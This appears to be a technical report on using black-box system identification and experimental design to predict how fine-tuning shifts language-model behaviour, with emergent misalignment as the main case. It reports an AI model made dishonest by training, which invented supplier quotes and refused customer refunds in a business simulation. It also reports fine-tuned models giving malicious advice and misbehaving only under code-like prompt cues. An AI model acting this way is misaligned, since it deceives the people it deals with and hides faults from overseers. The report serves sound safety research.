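# Black-box system identification for predicting how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour

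## The prediction problem and the method borrowed from engineering

System identification is the engineering practice of building a mathematical model of a dynamic system from measurements of its inputs and outputs. Engineers use it when deriving the equations from physics would take too long or produce a model too complicated to use, as with a helicopter or a city's district heating. In the black-box version, they use only the measurements and ignore the system's internal workings. A language model in training is also a dynamic system, because its behaviour changes as it receives data at each step. The same procedure might therefore predict how a planned set of training data will change a model's behaviour, before anyone runs the training or releases the result. This application is not an established discipline. The method comes from control engineering, the experiments on language models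 come from machine learning, and the link between the two is mostly an inference.

### Training with side effects

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to add a skill or a manner, but it sometimes also changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 4.8 describes a case in its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which had been trained to improve its business skills and its robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic later found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and left it out of Opus 4.8.

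Leaving it out hurt performance in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. In a competitive version of the simulation, Opus 4.7 had invented price quotes while negotiating with suppliers and had paid none of the refunds its customers asked for. Opus 4.8 did not repeat the misconduct in Vending-Bench 2, but it finished with $2,992 at the maximum effort setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes this to Opus 4.8 falling for scammers more easily and getting worse deals. The two models differ in more than this training, so the gap only roughly measures its effect. Still, the skill and the dishonesty seem to have come from the same data, and a developer would have wanted to predict how much of each a given amount of that data would produce.

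Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, describe the source in this case as a business-skills dataset. Anthropic itself wrote "training", in a passage about training environments, so the source could have been either a fixed set of examples or a set of tasks with rewards. Either way, the result was a side effect, meaning a behaviour change outside the domain of the training data. People are bad at predicting side effects; machine learning researchers who read a dataset picked the behaviour it induces in 63% of trials, where guessing would score 50%.

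The best-studied side effect is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training set as 6,000 user requests for Python code, each with an answer containing a security vulnerability that the user didn't ask for and isn't warned about. After fine-tuning on this set, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on a list of 48 that Betley's team had registered beforehand. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the team picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting, so 6% is the fairer figure.

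Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect and found that it did not require code. They created datasets of bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and each produced more misalignment than the insecure code did. When asked for quick ways to get money, a GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong car advice listed robbing a bank first. Correct advice and secure code in the same format had no such effect, so the cause is the content of the answers, not fine-tuning itself.

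Whether this happens depends on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve open models on secure and on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, and had another model score 720 completions per fine-tuned model from 0 to 10 for alignment. Insecure code significantly lowered alignment on both seeds in only two of the twelve, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell in all four model families it tested, but the two open models among the four are also large, with 235 and 397 billion parameters. The smaller of these, Qwen3-235B, is one of the two models that Schreiber and Goldstein found were affected. The results are reasonably consistent if small models are mostly unaffected by this particular dataset.

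The random seed complicates prediction as much as model size does. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 3.1 points of alignment relative to its secure-code counterpart on one seed and 4.4 on the other. Llama-3.1-70B lost 2.1 points on one seed and 1.0 on the other, and the smaller loss was not statistically significant. The prediction target is therefore the outcome of a single training run, meaning one complete fine-tuning of one starting model on one dataset, in one order, with one random seed. Even a perfect predictor given everything except the seed would leave some of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

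### Turning behaviour into a number

The behaviour rate is the share of sampled answers to a fixed set of prompts that show a defined behaviour. Usually a second language model grades each answer against a written rubric. The prompts are part of the definition. The 20% and the 6% above come from the same experiment with different questions. Sampling also adds noise. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports using 30 answers to each of eight prompts. With that many answers, a true rate of 5% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. This calculation assumes that all 240 answers are independent, but answers to the same prompt are not.

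Rates are awkward to do arithmetic on because they stop at 0 and 1. If one dataset adds 60 points and another adds 50, they cannot add 110 together. Log-odds avoid this. For a rate p, the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is 0 at 50%, about −2.94 at 5%, and runs to infinity in both directions. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.718 wherever it happens. Starting from 5% it takes the rate to 12.5%, and starting from 50% to 73%. A move from 1% to 2% counts as 0.70 on this scale and a move from 50% to 51% as only 0.04, which suits rare and dangerous behaviours, where a doubling matters. The scale has a defect at the ends. A model that shows the behaviour in none of 100 answers has no finite log-odds, and analysts usually get round this by adding half an answer to each count. Nor does anything guarantee that the effects of two datasets really add up on the log-odds scale. It is a convenient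 first assumption, and experiments have to check it.

### The identification cycle

*Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's basic problem as finding a model that explains a system's recorded responses to a set of inputs and generalises to other inputs. This report calls such a model a "predictor", because "model" here already means the language model. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) divides the work into five steps: collecting data, choosing a class of predictors, selecting a structure within it, estimating the parameters, and validating the result.

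In fine-tuning, collecting data means choosing datasets, doses and an order, running the training, and pausing occasionally to measure how often a behaviour occurs. According to *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019), the experiment should be informative enough to keep the uncertainty from noise low. Twenty runs on the same mixture of data would not be informative enough to show the effects of other mixtures.

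The model class is the family of equations from which the predictor is chosen, such as linear difference equations or small neural networks. Selecting a structure means deciding details such as how many past measurements the predictor uses. Estimation then finds the parameter values that minimise the difference between predicted and measured outputs, as defined by a loss function such as the sum of squared errors.

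Validation tests the fitted predictor on training runs that were not used to fit it. According to *Nonlinear System Identification*, the test is whether the predictor meets the user's needs, which is a more practical standard than whether it is true. A predictor that is off by two percentage points may be accurate enough for choosing between two datasets, but not for showing that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one in ten thousand answers. When validation fails, the engineer repeats the process, and the kind of failure suggests what to change. If the predictor is inaccurate even on the runs used to fit it, it is probably too simple. If it is accurate on those runs but not on new ones, then probably either it is too flexible or the original runs were too similar to each other.

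Predictors also differ in how much they rely on knowledge of the system's internals. *Maximum a Posteriori Joint State Path and Parameter Estimation* (2017) defines white-box models as those built from first principles and knowledge of the internals, black-box models as general structures that relate input to output without regard to the internals, and grey-box models as a mix of the two.

An engineer treats a chemical plant as a black box because its true equations are unknown or too messy to use. A developer who fine-tunes a model wrote the code and knows the update equations exactly, but the only sure way to evaluate them is to run the training, which the predictor is meant to avoid. Outside customers must treat the model as a black box because they have only black-box access, meaning that they can choose inputs and observe outputs but cannot see weights, activations or gradients. For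 GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein could not even get checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from partway through training.

Ignoring a model's internals discards useful information. Wang and colleagues found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity, which they call a "toxic persona" feature, that separates misaligned from aligned fine-tunes and sometimes indicated misalignment before the sampled answers did. A grey-box predictor could use that signal, but a black-box predictor has only the recorded data. As *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* stresses, those data must therefore contain everything relevant about the system. This is a serious restriction for predicting side effects. If nobody measures dishonesty during the business-skills runs, a predictor fitted to those runs cannot forecast it.

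### Two systems, one model

Control engineers usually describe a system that moves in steps with a pair of equations, a form that Sivaranjani and colleagues also use. The first moves the system forward:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)).

Here k counts the steps, u is the input, and x is the state, which is everything about the system now that affects its future response. The second equation turns the state and the input into something measurable, the output y:

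y(k) = h(x(k), u(k)).

Applied to language models, the same two equations describe two different systems, and it is easy to confuse them.

In the training process, the input u(k) is a batch of training data. The state is the weights together with the optimiser's memory, which for most training algorithms consists of running averages of past gradients. Two copies of a model with equal weights but different optimiser memories will behave the same now but change differently when trained on the next batch. The output is a behaviour rate on a fixed set of prompts. This system is easy to experiment on because sampling answers does not change the weights. An experimenter with a checkpoint can also try another input from the same starting point, which is not possible with an industrial system such as a blast furnace. Training settings such as the learning rate are inputs too. When Schreiber and Goldstein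 cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 0.03 times its usual value, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared and 97.7% of the task performance remained. A predictor must either include such settings or hold only for one fixed training recipe.

In the deployed model the weights no longer change. The inputs are prompts, tool results and anything else that arrives in the conversation, and the state is the conversation so far, which starts afresh with each new user. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show how much the inputs alone can change behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On the standard questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for every mixture up to 90% insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate rose to 22.3% for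 the model with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one with 90%. The added instruction raised the log-odds of a misaligned answer by more than 4, while going from 20% to 90% insecure code under that instruction raised them by about 0.15.

So a predictor of the training process that used only the standard questions would have classified all these datasets as safe, and it would have been right for those questions. The function h connects the two systems, so the apparent effect of training depends on the prompts used to measure it. Further training can widen the difference between results on different prompts. Wang and colleagues returned a misaligned model to normal, by their measurements, with about 200 harmless examples, whereas Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment after 10,000 harmless examples when the prompt contained code-like cues. The measured output can return to its starting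 value even though part of the state has not.

### A running example

A small example makes the training process concrete. All its numbers are invented. A model shows some unwanted behaviour in 5% of its answers, and a developer fine-tunes it in blocks of 50 steps, using two types of data. Let y be the change in the log-odds of the behaviour since the start, and let u1 and u2 be the amounts of the two data types in a block, each on a scale from 0 to 1. From one block to the next,

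y(k+1) = 0.8 y(k) + 0.3 u1(k) + 0.1 u2(k).

Each block keeps four fifths of the shift built up over earlier blocks and adds the effect of the new data. Type 1 data has three times the effect of the same amount of type 2 data. If both amounts are 0, the block consists of neutral data and the shift fades.

If the developer trains on type 1 only, u1 = 1 and u2 = 0. The first block gives y = 0.3, the second gives 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.54, and the third gives 0.8 × 0.54 + 0.3 = 0.732. Multiplying the starting odds, 5/95 = 0.0526, by e^y gives the new odds, which can be converted back to a rate. After five blocks, y is 1.008 and e^y is 2.74, so the odds are 0.144 and the rate is 0.144/1.144, or 12.6%.

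| Blocks | y, type 1 only | Rate | y, type 2 only | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 0 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.300 | 6.6% | 0.100 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 0.540 | 8.3% | 0.180 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.732 | 9.9% | 0.244 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0.886 | 11.3% | 0.295 | 6.6% |
| 5 | 1.008 | 12.6% | 0.336 | 6.9% |
| Long run | 1.500 | 19.1% | 0.500 | 8.0% |

At its long-run value, y stops changing because the push and the fading balance. For type 1, y = 0.8y + 0.3, so 0.2y = 0.3 and y = 1.5. For type 2, y = 0.8y + 0.1, so 0.2y = 0.1 and y = 0.5. In both cases, five blocks move y about two thirds of the way to its long-run value, because 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

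With both types at full dose, the long-run shifts add up to y = 2, a rate of 28%. Adding the two rises in percentage points would instead give 22%. The order of the data also affects the result. Five blocks of type 1 followed by five neutral blocks leave the rate at 6.8%, while the same blocks in the reverse order leave it at 12.6%. A predictor that uses only the totals in a dataset would give both runs the same prediction.

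In the example, the first block moves y the most and every later block moves it less, but Schreiber and Goldstein saw nearly the reverse in one real run with DeepSeek-V3.1. Over the first eight of 40 steps, the model learned 93% of the task of writing insecure code while its alignment hardly moved. Its alignment fell sharply only after that. Replacing 0.8 in the equation with another number between 0 and 1 would not reproduce this pattern, because a constant dose would still make the shift rise fastest at the start. A predictor of that run would therefore need a different structure.

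## Designing fine-tuning experiments that reveal the response

An experiment can miss a pattern such as the late fall in DeepSeek-V3.1's alignment if the experimenter chooses the wrong training data or measures each run's behaviour in the wrong way. Statisticians and control engineers worked out most of the rules for both choices long ago. Recent work applying these rules to language models mostly concerns pretraining, the long initial training on general text, and usually measures loss rather than behaviour.

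### What to measure, and when

A single misalignment rate is too coarse to be an experiment's only measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that fine-tuned models with the same rate on the eight standard questions can misbehave in different ways. It therefore scores eight behaviours separately and uses matched harmless datasets as controls. Measuring more behaviours requires only more sampling, and if the developer keeps the checkpoints, researchers can still measure behaviours they think of later.

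Test prompts should not push the model towards the behaviour being measured. Schreiber and Goldstein used 240 unfinished sentences, 30 in each of eight categories, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this sentence by describing ending the friendship after training on secure code, and confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

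They also measured each run about eight times over its 40 or so steps. In the seven runs that became significantly misaligned, the last safe checkpoint came anywhere from step 8 to step 36. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 on one seed and step 12 on the other. Measuring only at the end would have hidden these differences in timing. Intermediate measurements take little compute compared with new runs, and can partly replace new runs. *RegMix-D* (2026), a method for choosing pretraining data, uses the whole loss curve of each small run. With 128 runs, it outperformed its predecessor, RegMix, which used 512 runs but only their final losses. But all the measurements in one run share a seed, so they don't measure how much seeds matter.

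### Sampling noise, judge error and seeds

For n independent answers and a true rate p, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 answers and a rate of 5%, that is 1.1 percentage points. Telling 5% from 8% takes more answers than one might expect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03² ≈ 1,050 per model.

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). In the running example, one block of type 2 data raises the rate from 5% to 5.5%, and detecting that change would take about 31,000 answers per model. Five blocks raise it to 6.9%, which would take about 2,500 answers per model to detect. Increasing the dose often takes less work than collecting enough answers to detect a smaller change.

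The formula treats answers as independent. This is harmless if the rate describes only the prompts tested, but it can understate the error if the rate is meant to describe the wider class of questions they came from. Suppose there are eight prompts with 50 answers each. One prompt produces the behaviour 40% of the time and the other seven never do, so the average is 5%. The standard error of that average is 0.9 points for those eight prompts, slightly less than the formula gives, but about 5 points for the wider class. Reducing the larger error requires more prompts, because more answers to the same ones would hardly change it.

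Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the statistics for such cases. *evalci* (2026), a software implementation, cites Miller for the finding that accounting for repeated answers to a question can more than triple the standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the problem by resampling whole questions, and checks this procedure by comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

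Testing a model on the same prompts before and after training removes much of the variation between prompts from the comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. If two models each get about half the questions right and the analysis compares only their overall scores, the scores must differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models question by question, and averaging several answers to each question, lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

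The judge adds an error that more answers cannot remove. Let q₁ be the share of bad answers that it flags and q₀ the share of acceptable answers that it passes. If the true rate is θ, the measured rate will on average be

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.98, a true 5% becomes 6.4%, and a model that never misbehaves scores 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reverses the equation:

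θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The correction needs good estimates of q₀ and q₁ from a calibration set. If q₀ were really 0.96, the same measured 6.4% would mean a true rate of 2.8%. False alarms are therefore the main worry for rare behaviours. Fine-tuning can also change a model's style, which can change the judge's error rates, so it is safer to calibrate on answers from both before and after training.

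A judge's consistency is weak evidence that its scores are accurate. When Schreiber and Goldstein had their judge score the same answers again, 94% of the scores were identical, but the judge's agreement with a second judge was only moderate (a rank correlation of 0.60). Misalignment rates also depend on the cut-off score that separates misaligned answers from the rest. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied this cut-off between 50 and 90 and found that the rates changed, though the pattern before and after fine-tuning did not. Predicting the rates themselves therefore requires a single cut-off, fixed in advance.

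Variation between random seeds is the largest source of error in some experiments. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one recipe with new seeds, which changed only the order of the data and the starting values of the added weights. Results varied between runs by roughly twice the sampling error of the paper's 1,000-question test. In three models, including Llama-3.1-70B, Schreiber and Goldstein found a significant effect on only one of the two seeds.

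Suppose the rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across seeds. One run with 400 answers then has a total standard error of 2.3 points. Sampling 4,000 answers from that run reduces the error only to 2.0 points, whereas four runs with 400 answers each reduce it to 1.1. Once sampling error is well below the variation between seeds, extra money is better spent on more runs than on more answers per run.

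### Inputs that vary enough

Write the running example as y(k+1) = a y(k) + b₁u₁(k) + b₂u₂(k), and suppose that the developer doesn't know that a = 0.8, b₁ = 0.3 and b₂ = 0.1. If every run uses u₁ = u₂ = 0.5, the equation becomes

y(k+1) = a y(k) + 0.5(b₁ + b₂).

The runs can determine only the sum b₁ + b₂ = 0.4, however many are done. The pairs (b₁, b₂) = (0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.3) and (0.4, 0) fit equally well, and all three correctly predict a long-run rate of 12.5% for this mixture. But for training on type 1 alone, they predict 19%, 8% and 28% respectively.

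An input has persistent excitation if it varies enough for the data to determine every parameter. To check this, put the quantities on the right-hand side of the equation into a vector, the regressor φ(k) = (y(k), u₁(k), u₂(k)). Its outer product φφᵀ is the table of every entry multiplied by every entry. Adding these tables over all blocks gives the information matrix:

M = Σ φ(k)φ(k)ᵀ.

If the noise is independent with standard deviation σ, the errors of a least-squares fit have a covariance of about σ²M⁻¹. When u₁ = u₂ in every block, two columns of M are identical, so its determinant is zero and M⁻¹ does not exist.

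Even when the matrix is invertible, the parameter estimates can be imprecise. *An Iterative Bayesian Approach for System Identification based on Linear Gaussian Models* (Tzikas and Kochenderfer, 2025) describes the standard remedy, D-optimal design, which chooses the inputs that maximise the matrix's determinant. This minimises the volume of the region in which the true parameters plausibly lie. The table compares four ways to use twelve one-block runs, each starting from the original model. Because y starts at 0, only b₁ and b₂ need estimating.

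| Twelve one-block runs | Determinant | Standard error of b₁ | Standard error of b₁ + b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 at (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | none: b₁ has no unique estimate | 0.58σ |
| 6 at (0.6, 0.4), 6 at (0.4, 0.6) | 1.44 | 1.47σ | 0.58σ |
| 6 at (1, 0), 6 at (0, 1) | 36 | 0.41σ | 0.58σ |
| 4 at (1, 0), 4 at (0, 1), 4 at (1, 1) | 48 | 0.41σ | 0.41σ |

Slightly uneven mixtures give a unique answer, but they would need 13 times as many runs as pure data types to estimate b₁ equally well. The last row is the D-optimal design when a run can include both types at full dose. It estimates b₁ + b₂ better than the pure runs do but b₁ − b₂ worse (0.71σ against 0.58σ), so the pure runs are better for a developer who only wants to know which dataset is worse.

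With 400 answers per run and a rate near 5%, σ is about 0.23 in log-odds, before counting variation between seeds. The standard error of b₁ in the two better designs is then about 0.09. Twelve runs would be enough to detect the effect of type 1 data (0.3) fairly clearly, but not the effect of type 2 data (0.1).

A related problem arises if the two types always fill a fixed training budget, because their shares then sum to one and are collinear with an intercept c, the effect of fine-tuning whatever the data. This effect can be real, since Schreiber and Goldstein saw some loss of alignment even after training on secure code. But adding 0.1 to c and subtracting 0.1 from both b₁ and b₂ leaves every prediction unchanged. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, follow the usual practice and drop the intercept, so each coefficient becomes the predicted response to training on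 that type alone. This works for comparing mixtures, but the developer also needs runs on neutral data to find out how much of the response comes from fine-tuning itself.

The experiment also needs variation over time. Once a run on the half-and-half mixture has reached its long-run value of y = 1, every further block gives the same equation, 1 = a + 0.5(b₁ + b₂). That equation alone can't determine even a, which sets how quickly the effect fades. Estimating a requires measuring y while it is still changing, or changing the training data partway through the run.

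### Comparing the designs

The next table gives the main options for five data types. The numbers of runs are minimums for one seed.

| Design | Runs | What it can separate | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset at a time, plus a control | 6 | The effect of each dataset alone | Whether effects add |
| Full factorial | 32 | Every effect and interaction | Effects of order |
| Half factorial | 16 | Main effects, if some interactions are negligible | Effects that share a pattern of runs |
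| Random subsets of examples | One per estimated effect, usually hundreds | Effects of examples or small groups | Small effects from seed noise |
| Mixtures with a fitted regression | 5, or 15 with pairwise terms | Effects of shares | Effects of order, if the mixture is constant |
| The same data in a different order | 2 per pair of types | Fading and dependence on sequence | Effects of dose, if totals never change |
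| Pulses of one type from a checkpoint | 5 short ones | The immediate response at that checkpoint | Delayed effects |

Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) prove in *LinMix* that training each run on a single data source is the best possible design if the sources' effects add and their shares of the training mix are unconstrained. But such runs can't test whether the effects add. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* covers thirteen datasets and eight models, but it trains on one dataset at a time, so it doesn't show what any two of them do together.

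A factorial design tests every combination of including or omitting each dataset. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five changes to architecture and training method, not to data. It ran 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each with one to five of the changes, using two seeds per combination. The largest gains mostly combined, though smaller interactions also repeated. Leaving out combinations causes aliasing, where two effects produce the same pattern across the chosen runs. For example, if the only four runs use dataset A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three together, the effect of C cannot be separated from the interaction between A and B.

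A factorial design also measures each dataset's effect more precisely, as long as including one dataset doesn't displace another. With three datasets, training once on every combination takes eight runs, so the effect of dataset A can be estimated by comparing the four runs that include it with the four that don't. Training twice on each dataset alone and adding two control runs also takes eight runs, but each effect is then estimated from only two runs and two controls, which doubles the variance of the estimate.

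Random subsets suit questions about individual examples. Datamodels, which predict a model's output from the examples in its training set, and Simfluence, a training-run simulator, both use this design. It requires many runs because a single example among thousands usually has a tiny effect. If every subset has the same size, the problem with the intercept also returns.

Most recent work uses mixtures of different kinds of text. RegMix, a 2025 method, trained 512 models of 1 million parameters on random mixtures of 17 kinds of text, fitted a regression to their losses, and used it to choose the mixture for a much larger model. Mao and Du reanalysed these runs and found that the kinds of text interact. Scientific papers, code and legal text looked unhelpful by themselves but lowered the loss when combined with web text. On new mixtures, an additive predictor had a rank correlation of 0.90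 with the actual losses. Adding selected pairwise terms raised it to 0.94, and a flexible method based on decision trees reached 0.99.

Mao and Du also asked whether choosing the mixtures better would allow fewer than 512 runs. They used I-optimal design, which minimises the average variance of the predictions rather than the uncertainty of the parameters. The design set most shares to 0, one half or 1, whereas RegMix had spread them out. In simulations, about 350 such runs ranked mixtures as well as the original 512. The simulated losses came from the same kind of equation the design assumed, so the real saving could be smaller.

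Baniecki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training models. Random mixtures that stay close to the natural proportions of the data differ too little from each other. With 288 kinds of text and 1,024 runs, no regression on such mixtures achieved a rank correlation above 0.39. They instead included each kind either at its maximum permitted share or not at all. With those runs, a simple linear predictor did as well as the best nonlinear one. The mixtures selected with it for a model with about 1 billion parameters improved benchmark accuracy by 11% on average over the best earlier method, though each mixture had only one training run.

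This need not conflict with the interactions in the RegMix data, because a linear predictor can be good enough for picking a mixture and still be wrong about what two particular datasets do together. *Olmix* (2026), another successor to RegMix, compared several regressions on up to 118 runs and got the best fit from a log-linear one, in which effects add inside an exponential. Some mixed runs are worth including when studying side effects, since the question may well be about two particular datasets.

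These methods predict losses and benchmark scores. Even DMO, which *CausalMix* (2026) describes as drawing on scaling laws for fine-tuning, minimises a validation loss. The methods are also practical only because they use small models in place of large ones. Baniecki and colleagues fitted a predictor to models with 30 million parameters, and it ranked the results for models with 60 and 100 million almost perfectly. This substitution may not work for predicting side effects. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, fine-tuning on insecure code consistently misaligned only very large models, so hundreds of runs on small models could all miss the effect.

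If the experiment has to use the large model itself, the developer may be able to afford only a few dozen runs. Forty runs with two seeds per condition cover 20 conditions, which is just enough to fit the 15 terms of a pairwise predictor for five data types and leave five conditions for testing it. A pairwise predictor for RegMix's 17 data types has 153 terms.

Pulses, or short bursts of training, are the design that needs the least compute. In *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) trained copies of a checkpoint for eight steps each, on 32 examples of one of four artificial tasks. They recorded how the losses on five test sets changed, then used those responses to predict the effect of training on 32 examples of mathematics, code, science or reading. On Granite-3.1-8B, whose model family they had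 left out of the fitting, the standardised error was 0.54, compared with 1.17 for a predictor that used only the model's current scores.

They also prove when pulses suffice for a locally linear response: the effect of the new data must be a weighted sum of the pulses' effects. If the pulses are nearly alike, small measurement errors cause large prediction errors. Borrowing from other models is also risky in practice. On GLM-4-9B, one version of their predictor got the direction of the science data's effect wrong wherever the direction was clear. Four repeats gave the same result, so this was not just noise.

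A pulse is also too short to reveal some side effects. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained for 8 steps on 1,024 examples of insecure code, 32 times as many as a pulse contains, before its alignment changed noticeably. A developer could apply pulses at several checkpoints in a longer run to at least see whether the response changes as training proceeds.

### Inputs that work for every candidate system

The designs above assume a particular equation. In control theory, Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025), in *Experiment design using prior knowledge on controllability and stabilizability*, call an input sequence universal if it yields enough data to identify any system in a set of candidates, whatever the starting state. They prove that a universal input exists only if every candidate is controllable, meaning that suitable inputs can move the state from any value to any other.

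The reason is easiest to see in a system that isn't controllable. The running example could also include a hidden quantity z, with z(k+1) = 0.9z(k), that no training data affects. If z starts at 0, it stays there, and no experiment can reveal the 0.9. In a language model, a behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger phrase might be similar if nothing in the experimental data affects it.

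For controllable linear systems with n state variables, an input is universal exactly when it is persistently exciting of order n + 1. Sivaranjani and colleagues define this condition with a Hankel matrix, in which each column stacks as many consecutive inputs as the order. The input meets the condition if no row is a weighted sum of the others. The running example has one state variable and two inputs, so each column stacks the doses of two consecutive blocks and the matrix has four rows. For these rows to be independent, the matrix needs at least four columns, which takes five blocks. The sequence type 1, type 1, type 2, type 2, neutral passes. Replacing the neutral block with type 1 makes it fail, because the two doses then sum to one in every block, which makes the rows dependent. The experiment might still succeed from some starting states, but success is no longer guaranteed.

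With m inputs and n state variables, the shortest such sequence has (m + 1)(n + 1) − 1 blocks. Two data types and ten state variables therefore require 32 blocks. If the state were all seven billion of a model's weights, the same two data types would require about 21 billion. The theorem also assumes a linear, noise-free system whose whole state the experimenter can measure. For fine-tuning, it is therefore only a guide to designing data for a simple approximate predictor. It can't guarantee that an experiment would expose every behaviour a model might develop.

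Choosing each input after seeing the previous results can shorten the experiment. Shakouri and colleagues point out that inputs chosen this way adapt to the particular system, while a universal input has to work for every system. Tzikas and Kochenderfer refit the predictor after each result and pick the next input that would most reduce its uncertainty. Fine-tuning suits this approach because a developer can return to a saved checkpoint and try a different input.

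### Covering a nonlinear response

D-optimal designs for linear predictors put runs at the extremes. If the response to dose is a straight line, measurements at zero and full dose locate it best, but they would miss any bend in between. Witmeur, Cruz and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* that the main error for flexible nonlinear predictors is usually bias, meaning that the chosen equation has the wrong shape over part of the range. Repeating measurements at the same points reduces noise but not bias. Space-filling designs are instead meant to spread the data evenly over all the states that matter.

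Covering a system's range of states is difficult because the experimenter can choose only the inputs. Witmeur and colleagues divided the range of states into cells and trained a program by trial and error to choose inputs, rewarding it mainly for reaching new cells. On two simulated systems, a spring with nonlinear stiffness and an oscillator, it covered the states better overall than standard test signals and an earlier space-filling method. Designing inputs this way requires a model of the system that the inputs are meant to help identify. Witmeur and colleagues used the exact equations, which nobody has in a practical problem. Experimenters usually use a rough model from a preliminary experiment instead.

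Testing every combination of fine-tuning conditions is impractical, since five doses of each of five data types already make 3,125 combinations, before varying the order or learning rate. A developer could realistically start with a few runs at the extremes, measure them often, and then run the intermediate doses where the behaviour seems to change fastest. In the DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the same approach would mean taking more checkpoints just after step 8 and fewer near the end.

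## Fitting simulators to past training runs

Once the experiments are done, the developer has to turn their logs into a predictor. The closest existing work to literal system identification of fine-tuning is *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023), which fitted training-run simulators to the logs of earlier runs and tested them on held-out runs. A training-run simulator is a learned model that uses little compute to predict how a loss or behaviour will change over a planned sequence of training data. The work grew out of training data attribution, which tries to trace a model's outputs back to individual training examples, but the procedure is almost the one a control engineer would follow.

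### Two numbers per training example

Simfluence predicts the loss on a single test example, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Let L(t) be this loss after training step t, and let c_t be the batch of training examples in that step. The equation is

L(t) = α(c_t) L(t − 1) + β(c_t).

Each training example i has two numbers, Aᵢ and Bᵢ. The sum of the A's in a batch gives α(c_t), which scales the existing loss, and the sum of the B's gives β(c_t), which raises or lowers it by a fixed amount. To simulate a run, the developer measures the loss once before training, computes L(1) from the first batch, then uses that prediction and the next batch to compute L(2), and so on. The simulation uses no later loss measurements, so small errors can build up.

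The scaling accounts for redundancy between examples. Suppose two examples teach the same thing, each with A = 0.5 and B = 0, and the model trains on them one at a time from a loss of 100. Whichever comes first lowers the loss to 50, and the other lowers it to 25. The later example contributes half as much because the model has already learned most of what it teaches. An additive method has to give each example one fixed score. Averaging over both orders gives a score of −37.5, which correctly predicts a loss of 25 after both examples but predicts 62.5 after only one, when the actual loss is 50. If the developer trains on both and then repeats one, the additive method predicts −12.5, which is impossible for a loss, instead of 12.5.

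If two training examples each halve the loss, their order changes how much each one reduces it but not the final loss. Order affects the final loss when some examples scale the loss and others subtract from it. If one example halves the loss and another subtracts 10, a starting loss of 100 falls to 40 when the halving comes first and to 45 when it comes last.

The same distinction matters for unwanted behaviour. In the running example, the types of data differed only in how much they added to the shift in log-odds. Suppose the developer also has corrective data that halves the existing shift and adds nothing. After five blocks of type 1 data, the rate of the behaviour is 12.6%, and one block of corrective data brings it down to 8.0%. The same block leaves the original model's rate at 5%, because there is no shift to halve. An additive score estimated from the first case would wrongly predict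 that the original model's rate falls to 3.1%.

### How much data the fit needs

Guu and colleagues choose the A's and B's by ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large coefficients:

Σ [L(t) − α(c_t) L(t − 1) − β(c_t)]² + λ Σ (Aᵢ² + Bᵢ²).

During fitting, L(t − 1) is the measured loss and not a simulated one, so this is a linear regression with an exact solution.

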